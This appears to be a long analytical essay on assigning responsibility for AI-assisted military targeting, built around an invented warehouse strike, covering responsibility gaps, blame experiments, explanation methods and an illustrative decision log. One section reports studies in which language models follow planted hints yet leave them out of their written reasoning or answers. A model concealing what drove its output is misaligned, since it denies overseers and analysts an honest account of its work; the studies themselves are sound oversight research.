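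The supplier would still have to answer for its own work, including updates. If a new version of Claude left out conflicting reports more often, Anthropic might be the only one able to notice before analysts relied on it. A contract could require the company to disclose such changes and let the Pentagon keep the old version until it had tested the new one. A supplier that concealed a known decline in the model's performance would have a poor defense, even if it had no say in how the Pentagon used the model.

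## Why responsibility is hard to divide among many people and machines

Every legal route starts by identifying one person or body and what they did wrong, which is difficult when a strike results from many small contributions. Suppose again that the warehouse held food. A clerk left its database entry out of date, an engineer trained the detector on too few pictures of food trucks, an officer lowered the cutoff for alerts, an analyst spent 20 seconds on the case, and a commander trusted the analyst. Each of them may have a fair excuse, yet it would be strange to tell the families that nobody was responsible. The strike on the school in Minab also had a long chain of contributors.

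### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Sometimes the only difficulty is finding out who did what, and better records would help. But even a perfect log of the warehouse strike would not help if everyone knew who did what and no single contribution looked bad enough to deserve the blame that the outcome seems to call for.

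Thompson assessed responsibility by asking whether each official's act or omission made a difference, and whether that official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the most senior official, because that excuses everyone else and is unfair if the official could not have known. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, because that gives no individual in it a reason to act differently next time.

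*Bad, Mad and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a chapter on military teams of people and AI, recounts how the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies own their programs without accepting liability for them.

Adding people can also make an error more likely to get through. Suppose five people check every target and their misses are independent. If each works carefully and catches 80 percent of errors, only about one error in 3,000 gets past all five. If each relaxes because four colleagues are also checking, and catches only 30 percent, about one error in six gets through. Each person can then point out that four others missed the same error.

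### When nobody seems to be at fault

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be held responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, trace the idea to a 2004 essay by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He starts from the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. A driver whose car crashes because a wheel comes off is not to blame if she drove responsibly, had the car checked and could not have foreseen the failure. A machine that learns may change its behavior in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict, so they may lack the control that blame requires. In that case nobody is left to blame, since blaming the machine makes little sense either.

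In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, flown by an AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argued that it would be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible, just as it would be unfair to hold parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He thought punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Since he believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for killing, he concluded that armed forces must not use such weapons.

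This argument does not apply directly to decision support, because the detector did not bomb the warehouse and the commander could have refused to bomb it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, still treats the responsibility gap as a core concern for decision support, because teams of people and AI may distribute agency in ways that obscure who is responsible. But someone is still responsible even when it is hard to tell who. A true gap exists only if the commander controlled the strike but had no fair chance to learn that it should be refused.

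On this version, whether there is a responsibility gap depends on the analyst's working conditions. An analyst who has a second source and ten minutes to consult it has a fair chance to discover the food, but may not without them. Someone more senior usually decided how much time and how many sources the analyst would have, so that person may be at fault even when there seems to be a gap.

Kneer and Christen also summarize work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish four gaps:

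| Gap | What is missing | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone relied reasonably on someone else |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision | The staff cannot say why the detector marked the building |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can obtain | The military keeps its inquiry secret |
| Active responsibility | People aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Nobody thinks checking the database is their job |

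Publishing the inquiry would help with public accountability but would not make anyone blameworthy. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with machine swarms in emergencies, argues that a nominal human supervisor does not close any of these gaps. This is clearly true of active responsibility, because supervisors who can't tell good outputs from bad ones can't prevent much. It is less obvious for moral accountability, since even a supervisor with little influence could keep records and explain what the team did.

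*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability in groups of people and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. The theorem applies to a targeting cell only if the cell meets those conditions, and commanders have some choice over how a cell works.

### Agency spread between people and machines

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who coauthored the 2024 report on decision support with Nadibaidze and Zhang, describes agency in military decisions as distributed between people and machines. Agency here means the capacity to make choices and act on them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes the traditional picture, in which a person forms an intention, makes a conscious decision and acts, and a consequence follows. With AI, the choices that matter are also spread across the system's design, data, training and testing, and the laws that govern it.

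Suppose an analyst chooses a warehouse as a target from a list of 40 buildings that software has selected from thousands. The order of the list, the color of the boxes on the screen and the time allowed all affect which doubts occur to the analyst. The software's selections also depend on how people labeled images and set the cutoff. If developers train the software on analysts' past approvals, hurried approvals from last month also affect this month's list. Saying that a human decided is therefore accurate about the final click but explains little about how the warehouse became a target.

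People can misuse this view as an excuse. A program's influence on a choice does not mean that the program can share the blame, and a bad display does not make an analyst less at fault for ignoring an obvious warning. Bode's account is more useful for finding people whom an inquiry might overlook, such as the designer who left the date off the screen, than for deciding how much blame each deserves.

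### The nearest human takes the blame

Inquiries often overlook people who were further from the failure than the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

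In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Devitt writes that Uber had cut its test-car crews from two people to one the previous year, that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, and that the operator had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

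The Uber operator had neglected a duty she could have carried out, so some of the blame was fair. But researchers have known since studies of naval radar operators in the 1940s that people's attention drifts when they watch a system that rarely requires them to act. Uber could have expected a lone operator to lose concentration, and the people who removed the second crew member did not face charges. An operator who is at fault can still be a crumple zone if others who contributed as much escape blame.

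The political scientist Neta Crawford found that armed forces typically blame disproportionate civilian deaths on the failings of individuals. They may point to a few "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples" who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Crawford argued that such explanations hide the deaths that rules of engagement, procedures and training regularly produce. Devitt adds a third group, "cooked apples", who are good soldiers whom the military puts in a position where they cannot decide well. These soldiers may be blamed unfairly or suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of feeling that one's part in a war was wrong.

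Devitt also bases moral blame on what people knew and were free to do. Misinformed people do not deserve blame unless they kept themselves from learning the truth, and the food warehouse analyst may not have done so. Devitt's own military example, the discipline that followed the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, fits less well because those disciplined included a general as well as the aircrew.

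Devitt's Decision Responsibility Probes are interview questions for finding such positions before a force deploys a system. They extend the critical decision method, in which researchers take people back through a past decision. Interviewers ask people when they felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations and capable of deciding, and when they did not. They also ask which features of the process made the difference and how people worked out who or what was responsible.

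After an exercise, an analyst might say that she felt responsible while studying the image but not after the software passed the case on, and that she never felt able to judge a score with no date beside it. Engineers would then have a reason to add the date, and her superiors would have a reason to make clear that she can recall a case. After a real strike, the same answers could be used as evidence against her, so the probes are probably better suited to exercises than to investigations.

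Feelings are also an imperfect guide to the facts. The analyst may feel free even though the ranking has already excluded most of her options, and she may feel responsible for deaths she could not have prevented. The probes can show where to look for a problem, but finding out whether she was free requires information about the system, her orders and the time she had.

### Replies to the gap

One reply is that the law leaves no gap because machines cannot hold duties. Buying software does not transfer the Article 57 duty to verify a target, so somebody still had a duty to check what the warehouse held. Schieman, discussing Sparrow, grants that in an obvious sense people are responsible for what lethal robots do if people send them out.

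This shows that some people had a duty, but not that any of them breached it, since they may all have done what was feasible. Human errors can also happen without anyone breaching a duty, and convicting someone who took every reasonable precaution would be worse than convicting nobody. The gap in responsibility is objectionable mainly when a force could have avoided it, for instance by giving the analyst more time.

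Some philosophers accept that gaps in responsibility may occur but think the benefits of the technology can outweigh them. If better detectors halved the number of civilians killed, it might be acceptable that no one could be blamed for a few of the remaining deaths. This argument depends on evidence of the benefit, and a military force that claims the benefit should be able to produce the figures.

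Another reply is that people can share responsibility without each being less responsible. If two people push a car over a cliff, and either could have prevented it by refusing, each is fully responsible even though the other did half the work. By the same reasoning, blaming the commander does not have to reduce the blame on the officer who lowered the cutoff. Compensation, however, does have to be divided, because a family that receives $100,000 from the state should not receive the same sum again from the supplier for the same loss.

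This reply works against anyone who tries to avoid blame by pointing out how many others were involved. It applies less well to people who each contributed very little and could not have changed the result alone, and it gives no reason to blame the clerk as much as the commander. People who share responsibility for a death can deserve different amounts of blame because they knew different things.

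A more practical reply is to assign roles before a campaign. A force could name who keeps the database current, who sets the cutoff, who checks each alert against a second source and who may stop a strike. This addresses the lack of active responsibility, since a person who knows they are responsible for the database has a reason to update it. It also makes neglect easier to prove afterward, even if many others contributed to the harm.

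However, naming someone as responsible does not give them control. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, discuss the "double bind" of having a role without the authority to carry it out. If the force tells an analyst to verify 50 alerts an hour but provides only one source, the assignment makes the analyst a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. Some errors will also fall outside every role because nobody foresaw them. An assignment is fair only if it comes with the time, information and power that the task requires, and somebody has to be responsible for providing those.

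### Counting the changes that would have stopped the strike

Whether responsibility shrinks when people share it depends partly on what one measures. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, defines a degree of causal responsibility from 0 to 1. A factor that did not cause the outcome scores 0. Any other factor scores 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor would change the outcome. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning voter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the vote is 11 to 0, five others must switch before any one vote decides the election, so each voter scores 1/6.

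Suppose three reviewers see the warehouse target and all stay silent. If one objection would have stopped the strike, no other change was needed (k = 0), so each reviewer scores 1. If two objections were needed, one colleague would also have had to object (k = 1), so each scores 1/2. If all three were needed, two colleagues would also have had to object (k = 2), so each scores 1/3.

The first rule supports the claim that sharing responsibility need not reduce it. The three silent reviewers each score 1, for a total of 3, and each would still score 1 if there had been 30 of them. Scores fall when a rule makes each objection less powerful. A force that wants its reviewers to be fully responsible, in this causal sense, should let any one of them halt a strike.

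The measure also gives odd results. Suppose the strike stops only if the lawyer and at least one of two analysts object. All three people score 1/2, even though stopping the strike requires the lawyer but not any particular analyst. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes this kind of result and proposes counting all the groups through which a person could have mattered. One standard way to do this is the Shapley value, which averages a person's contribution over every order in which people could join a group. It gives the lawyer 2/3 and each analyst 1/6.

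But Shapley values divide a fixed total. Where one objection is enough, three silent reviewers get 1/3 each and 30 get 1/30 each, so each reviewer's responsibility shrinks as the group grows. Chockler and Halpern's score is a better measure of how close a reviewer came to being able to prevent the deaths, while the Shapley value is better for comparing reviewers or dividing a bill.

Neither number measures guilt. The detector also scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because there would have been no strike if it had not marked the warehouse. They state that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives the person had, both of which matter for moral judgment. In a later review, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), Chockler notes that the measure does qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility.

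Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. In the warehouse case, a reviewer might have thought there was a 10 percent chance that the building held only civilians. If the reviewer also knew that one objection would stop the strike and that nobody else would object, their degree of blame for staying silent would be 0.1.

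Suppose, however, that she was 90 percent sure that a colleague would object to a bad target. Her blame would then fall to 0.01, because she expected her silence to matter only one time in ten. Counting on colleagues to object thus reduces her blame, even though this habit is what lets errors past five checkers. Chockler and Halpern note that legal blame may depend on what a person *should* have known. If she should have known that her colleagues rarely object, her blame goes back up.

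### Measuring how much the operator adds

Counting changes after one strike does not help an engineer who has to design a system for thousands of decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore measure the average share of a human's contribution. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. For decision support, their formula is:

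Human causal responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about the action before the output is known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The score is 0 if the action can always be predicted from the output, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it.

Suppose "strike" and "no strike" are equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit, and the operator agrees with either output 95 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the operator scores about 0.29. An operator who agrees 80 percent of the time scores about 0.72. The score therefore differs from the share of outputs the operator rejects, which is 5 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

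Douer and Meyer also modeled a weapon that classifies targets and lets a human approve or stop each attack. They assumed that the human was rational, knew how accurate the machine was, and had some independent information. The human's score fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from lookalikes, and was close to 0 when the machine was more than three times as good. If time pressure is ignored, the score was the same whether the human had to approve an attack or could only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

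The operator's score rose again when the operator weighed errors differently from the machine's designers. If the designers cared much more about missing an enemy than about hitting a civilian, for example, an operator with the opposite priorities had good reason to overrule even a very accurate machine. An operator who adds little information may therefore still bring their own values to the decision. In one comparison, such a difference in priorities raised the operator's score from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

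A serious limit of the score is that it measures only an operator's independent influence on the pattern of actions, not merit or guilt. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, because the machine's output does not help predict the toss. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the output predicts every action perfectly. A careful analyst who checks each target and agrees with a good system 95 percent of the time gets the same 0.29 as a careless one who approves almost everything and rejects a few cases at random.

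An average can also obscure the most important cases. An operator who agrees 99 percent of the time scores only about 0.08, but the remaining 1 percent could include every school on the list. A low average would not excuse the operator in a particular strike if a clear warning was on the screen. The model also assumes the pattern of behavior is stable, which is doubtful in a war, where staff get tired and developers update the software.

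### Felt and measured responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Sound and defective items overlapped in length, so nobody could always be right. A red or green signal showed how a computer had classified the item. Half of the students had an easier task, which made them more accurate. Each student worked with both a good system and a poor one, and lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a sound one.

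The researchers then compared the share the model predicted for an ideal operator, the share they measured from the students' choices, and how responsible the students said they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own accuracy | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
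| High | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students felt less responsible when they worked with the better system, and they did contribute less. But the less accurate students interfered with that system far more than they should have, and their influence made the results worse than if they had followed its signal every time. A policy that tries to maximize human influence could also make results worse.

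In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones, but one had a much lower threshold for raising an alarm. That system caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65 percent of sound items. The students' measured share of responsibility rose from 43 percent with the ordinary threshold to 85 percent with the low one, and the responsibility they felt rose from 2.3 to 4.2. An officer who lowers the cutoff on a targeting system may therefore give analysts more of the work of sorting targets, and they will need time to do it.

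Across the six conditions of the two experiments, felt and measured responsibility were closely correlated (0.94). But the students' perception of the system's quality best explained how responsible they felt, ahead of their actual contribution. If operators respond in the same way, an impressive display could make an analyst feel less responsible even when the system is unreliable. This is a reason to compare answers to Devitt's probes with logs of what people did. However, the experiments used rectangles and small cash prizes, and people choosing bombing targets may feel very differently.

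The students judged another person's responsibility in the same situation much as they judged their own, but people who only watch seem to judge more harshly. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) describes a later experiment in which one person worked with a system while another looked on. The observers took too little account of the system's capabilities when they judged the user's responsibility. The users tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limits. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may blame users who were right to trust a system, which is close to what Elish describes.

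### Whom observers blame when both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and an automated system shared control of the car. When only one made a mistake, respondents blamed that one. When both did, they blamed the human more. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in two of the experiments, but under 3 points in another with 2,000 people. The machine also got less blame when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine, although its behavior was the same.

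*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* gives the clearest evidence for a moral crumple zone, in which people blame a human who had little control. Its participants held the driver primarily responsible for a crash even though they acknowledged that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid it.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found a similar pattern in four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had, for example, unfairly turned down loan applicants, but were not told which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, they gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people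 see an AI as having less autonomy, so the human seems to be the one who could have chosen otherwise. If they are right, a commander's formal approval of each target would itself be one reason people blame the commander.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people cases from driving, medicine and military decisions. Blame depended on who had violated a norm, and respondents blamed humans and machines similarly for violations. The more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, as if they were dividing a fixed amount. The view that responsibility can be shared without reducing anyone's share may be right philosophically, but if court members think like these respondents, a defense lawyer who shifts blame to the software will help the client.

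People also tend to hold a human less responsible for a decision when an AI plays a larger part in it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people judged an imagined legal decision. As the AI's role grew from low to high, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a 7-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The scenarios also described how much authority the human had, so respondents may have been following that description. The result is consistent with the bank studies, which compared an AI partner with a human one and did not vary how much the AI did. Similarly, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that people held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

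Kneer and Christen's own experiment comes closest to command in war. They gave 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's case, in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot, either a human or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still gave it a substantial share, though philosophers widely agree that this makes no sense. The general who sent the AI also got less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. A commander could therefore attract more blame by using a machine, while some of the blame for the killing falls on software that cannot answer for it.

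Most of these respondents judged short invented stories, and none sat on a court-martial. The AI pilot also acted alone, unlike a decision-support system. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier finding that may be more relevant to an analyst deciding whether to overrule a recommendation. Participants considered a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. An analyst who expects to be judged like the human pilot has a reason to approve the target even when in doubt.

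## What can be explained: model outputs, decision records and simple procedures

The analyst's blame for the warehouse strike depends partly on what they could have learned about the detector's output. Engineers can give operators several kinds of explanation, each answering a different question. None of them explains why a person decided to strike, so a force also needs a record of that decision.

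### Explaining how a model reached its output

Many methods for explaining an AI system use a second program to probe it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that this deals with one complicated program by adding another.

Software can show which parts of an image mattered most to a detector by slightly altering or covering each part, measuring how much the detector's score changes, and coloring the parts that changed it most. If the trucks outside the warehouse are highlighted and the roof isn't, the analyst learns where the evidence came from, but not what the detector took the trucks to be. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a photo of a dog came with two heatmaps, one marking the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that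 it was a transverse flute. The two heatmaps looked remarkably similar. In the same way, a highlighted truck might persuade an analyst that the detector had recognized a rocket carrier, even though the heatmap for a bread van would have highlighted the same pixels.

Some systems score a site from facts about it instead of pixels. Suppose one gives an average site 10 out of 100 and the warehouse 85. A feature-weight method divides the 75-point difference among the facts, for example 40 for the trucks, 20 for the guards and 15 for the distance to a known launch site. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each fact its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the score across combinations of facts. Since 20 facts can form more than a million combinations, the software often works from a random sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same case can therefore list different facts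 as the most important. The weights also show only how much each fact affected the model's score. A weight of 20 doesn't make guards good evidence of rockets, since a food store in a hungry city may have guards too.

Software can also retrieve similar past cases. The detector converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software finds the archived images with the closest lists. The analyst can then see what those sites turned out to be. But two images may have similar lists for irrelevant reasons, such as similar sand and shadows. If the ten closest cases are three confirmed rocket stores, one bakery and six sites that nobody checked, showing the analyst only the rocket stores makes weak evidence look strong.

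A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "without this vehicle, the detector would not have flagged the site." Software finds one by searching for a small change to the input that lowers the score below the cutoff. An analyst can then look at the vehicle again and judge whether it is a rocket carrier. However, many changes may have the same effect, and someone chooses which one to display. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have helped but conceals that being a man would have helped too. A targeting system could likewise display the counterfactual about the vehicle but omit that the same building in another neighborhood would have scored below the cutoff.

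### Scores, test results and sources

A confidence score often only compares the categories that a model has learned, even though it looks like a probability. Suppose a classifier knows rocket stores, barracks and workshops, and gives the warehouse raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The classifier has no category for food stores, so the 84 percent means only that "rocket store" fits better than the other two labels, not that there is an 84 percent chance of finding rockets.

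Operators probably most need to know how often the system is right in cases like the present one. Engineers estimate this by testing the system in similar conditions, such as at night or in dust, on sites whose real use they know. The more closely the tests match the present case, the fewer known sites there usually are. If a detector was right about 9 of 10 sites in dust storms, its true accuracy in those conditions could plausibly be from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. If the display shows "90 percent" without the number of tests, the operator cannot tell how uncertain that figure is.

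A list of data sources with their dates is the easiest explanation to produce, because the software only has to copy it from the files. A commander can use it to check how old the evidence is. But a list of everything the system received doesn't show which sources affected the output, and if the list is long, the commander may miss the one outdated entry that matters.

For many decisions, test results and dated sources are more useful than a heatmap.

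### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation of a credit decision cites the applicant's stable job. This would seem reasonable to a loan officer, but the model doesn't use that information.

Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing what it cites. If it cites trucks in an image, they can erase the trucks and run the detector again. If the score barely changes, the explanation was probably unfaithful. A large change is harder to interpret, because the edited image may be unlike anything in the training data. A faithful explanation is most useful when it reveals that the detector relied on something irrelevant, such as the color of the sand.

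A whole platform is harder to explain than a single model. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) warns that explanation methods help only up to a point, because decision-support systems often have several layers. For instance, one program may detect trucks, another track them, a third rank the site and a fourth write the summary. If the explanation of each step is faithful 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all four are faithful only about 66 percent of the time.

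Even a faithful explanation of a model's output gives causes, which are different from a decision-maker's reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that giving reasons requires recognizable concerns and beliefs, which opaque models lack. Operators who mistake causes for reasons may trust the output too much.

### A language model's written reasons

That mistake is especially easy to make with language models, such as the version of Claude that Maven has integrated, because they can write fluent reasons for an output. A model produces these reasons like the rest of its text, by predicting one piece after another, and no separate part inspects the calculation and reports on it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

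To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites an earlier study that found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

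A model's final answer can reveal less than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that a hint had pointed to. In 55.4 percent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgment in *Lie to Me*, yet in 92.5 percent of its cases the hint appeared only in the chain of thought. How open a model seems therefore depends on which text the analyst can read, and some developers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. These percentages are approximate, because Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and a model might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

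*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested ways to make models disclose more. Eleven leading models mentioned a hint in only 20.7 percent of trials, a figure that includes trials in which they did not follow it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. Instructing them to report any hints raised the figure to 100 percent, but they then also reported hints in 68.2 percent of the trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. So if an investigator told a model to list everything that influenced its summary of the warehouse, the list might include things that had no influence.

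These results don't show that most written reasons are false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that models with room to write more mentioned hints up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. The paper argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any written account of a huge calculation has to leave things out. The numbers also depend on who or what does the scoring. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

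For an analyst, though, an incomplete explanation can be as harmful as a false one. Suppose the file on the warehouse contains an old note that calls it a rocket store. A language model relies on the note but writes only that the trucks and guards suggest rockets. The analyst then counts the note and the model's assessment as two sources when there is only one. The studies used exam questions, so they don't show how often this would happen with intelligence files, and newer models may behave differently. It is safest to treat a model's written reasons as claims to check, for example by opening the drone image to see whether there are any guards.

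### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 Rudin urged people who make high-stakes decisions to use models they can read directly, so that they don't need a separate explanation that could misrepresent the model. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as a commercial program that can use far more information.

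A readable model for ranking sites might give three points for a rocket carrier, two for military radio traffic and one for guards, and flag any site with at least five points. An officer could see within seconds that food deliveries don't reduce the score. Finding the same omission in a neural network might take a long series of tests.

People disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that armed forces most want AI for complex, changing environments, which push developers toward opaque models. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Both may be right about different kinds of data. Readable rules are poor at finding trucks in raw drone video, but once a system has a table of facts about each site, a short list of rules may rank the sites about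 as well as a complicated model. A force could use a neural network to find the trucks and readable rules to decide which sites an analyst should look at first.

It may also be worth giving up some accuracy for a model that reviewers can understand, as an essay on The Forge, an Australian defense website, recommends. Suppose an opaque model makes 8 errors in 100 cases and a readable one makes 10. If reviewers catch one of the opaque model's errors and four of the readable model's, 7 errors remain with the opaque model and 6 with the readable one. A force would have to test whether its reviewers catch more errors with the readable model.

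### Wood's doubts about explanations in combat

Wood, a philosopher, doubts that explanations help soldiers much during an operation. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, or AI so simple that people already understand it. Soldiers can responsibly use a missile that homes in on radar signals if they can predict what it will do. Wood argues that a short explanation of an opaque system may leave out the factor that matters, while a full one requires time and expertise that soldiers lack in combat. If a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation.

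Wood puts more faith in people who know a particular system well, and compares them to the handler of a combat dog. Nobody can know what the dog is thinking, but a handler who has trained with it can often predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist could. Wood can distinguish six ways his own dog sniffs, and he doubts that a written guide would enable a stranger to do the same. He worries that explanations could do harm if a force treats them as a "check box" and puts people with little training in charge of the system. He thinks explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design systems and work out what went wrong.

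This argument is persuasive for a weapon that soldiers use repeatedly and whose mistakes they can see, the kind Wood mostly discusses. It is weaker for decision support. A handler learns by watching the dog, but an analyst may never find out what was in a building they passed on as a target. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, and much of what the analyst learned about the old one may no longer apply. Above all, the commander has to justify a particular attack, and familiarity with the detector isn't enough to do that.

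*Algorithmic fog of war* agrees with Wood that commanders in the field mainly need to foresee how a system will behave and cannot be expected to audit an algorithm. But they depend on engineers to find and report its weaknesses beforehand. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, and its operators did not know about weaknesses that better scrutiny during design could have revealed. The article also stresses that investigators need to be able to find out why a system failed. If they cannot, the people who chose to use it can escape blame by saying that they could not have foreseen the failure.

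Buijsman responds to a view close to Wood's, that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. He argues that accuracy does not guarantee good decisions, because people have to recognize when to follow the system, and good reasons would probably help them. Reasons also let people contest a decision. Someone who accepts every fact about the warehouse may still object to how the staff reasoned from them, but only if they know the reasoning. Buijsman concedes that current methods often fail to supply such reasons. He concludes that people should be able to explain the final decision itself, and that they may use opaque AI in a supporting role if its output does not largely replace their judgment.

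Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also put justification ahead of explanation. They argue that an effective explanation must give the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker, and that explanation methods cannot provide these for a model. A justification requires only good reasons for the decision, and they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Relevant test results could justify relying on the detector, but they would not justify bombing the warehouse.

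### A straightforward decision process

A force can make its decisions explainable even if some of its tools are not. A simple procedure has few steps, each with a named owner who gives a reason for their action. A log links the data, model version, output and decision. In this invented record for the warehouse, software fills in the middle column and each owner writes the reason.

| Step and owner | What the software records | The owner's reason |
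|---|---|---|
| Set the detector: Maj. Ortega | Version 4.2; cutoff lowered from 90 to 80 on May 1 | The enemy has spread out its launchers. We accept more false alerts and will check each one. |
| Check the alert: Sgt. Holm | Drone image from May 3, 02:10; score 84; database entry last confirmed in 2017; image open for 4 minutes, radio intercept of May 2 open for 2 minutes | Two trucks look like rocket carriers. The intercept mentions rockets at "the warehouse." We have no view inside. |
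| Estimate civilian harm: Capt. Lind | No-strike list of May 2; up to 40 people inside before 06:00, probably none after | There may be a night shift. I recommend waiting until it ends. |
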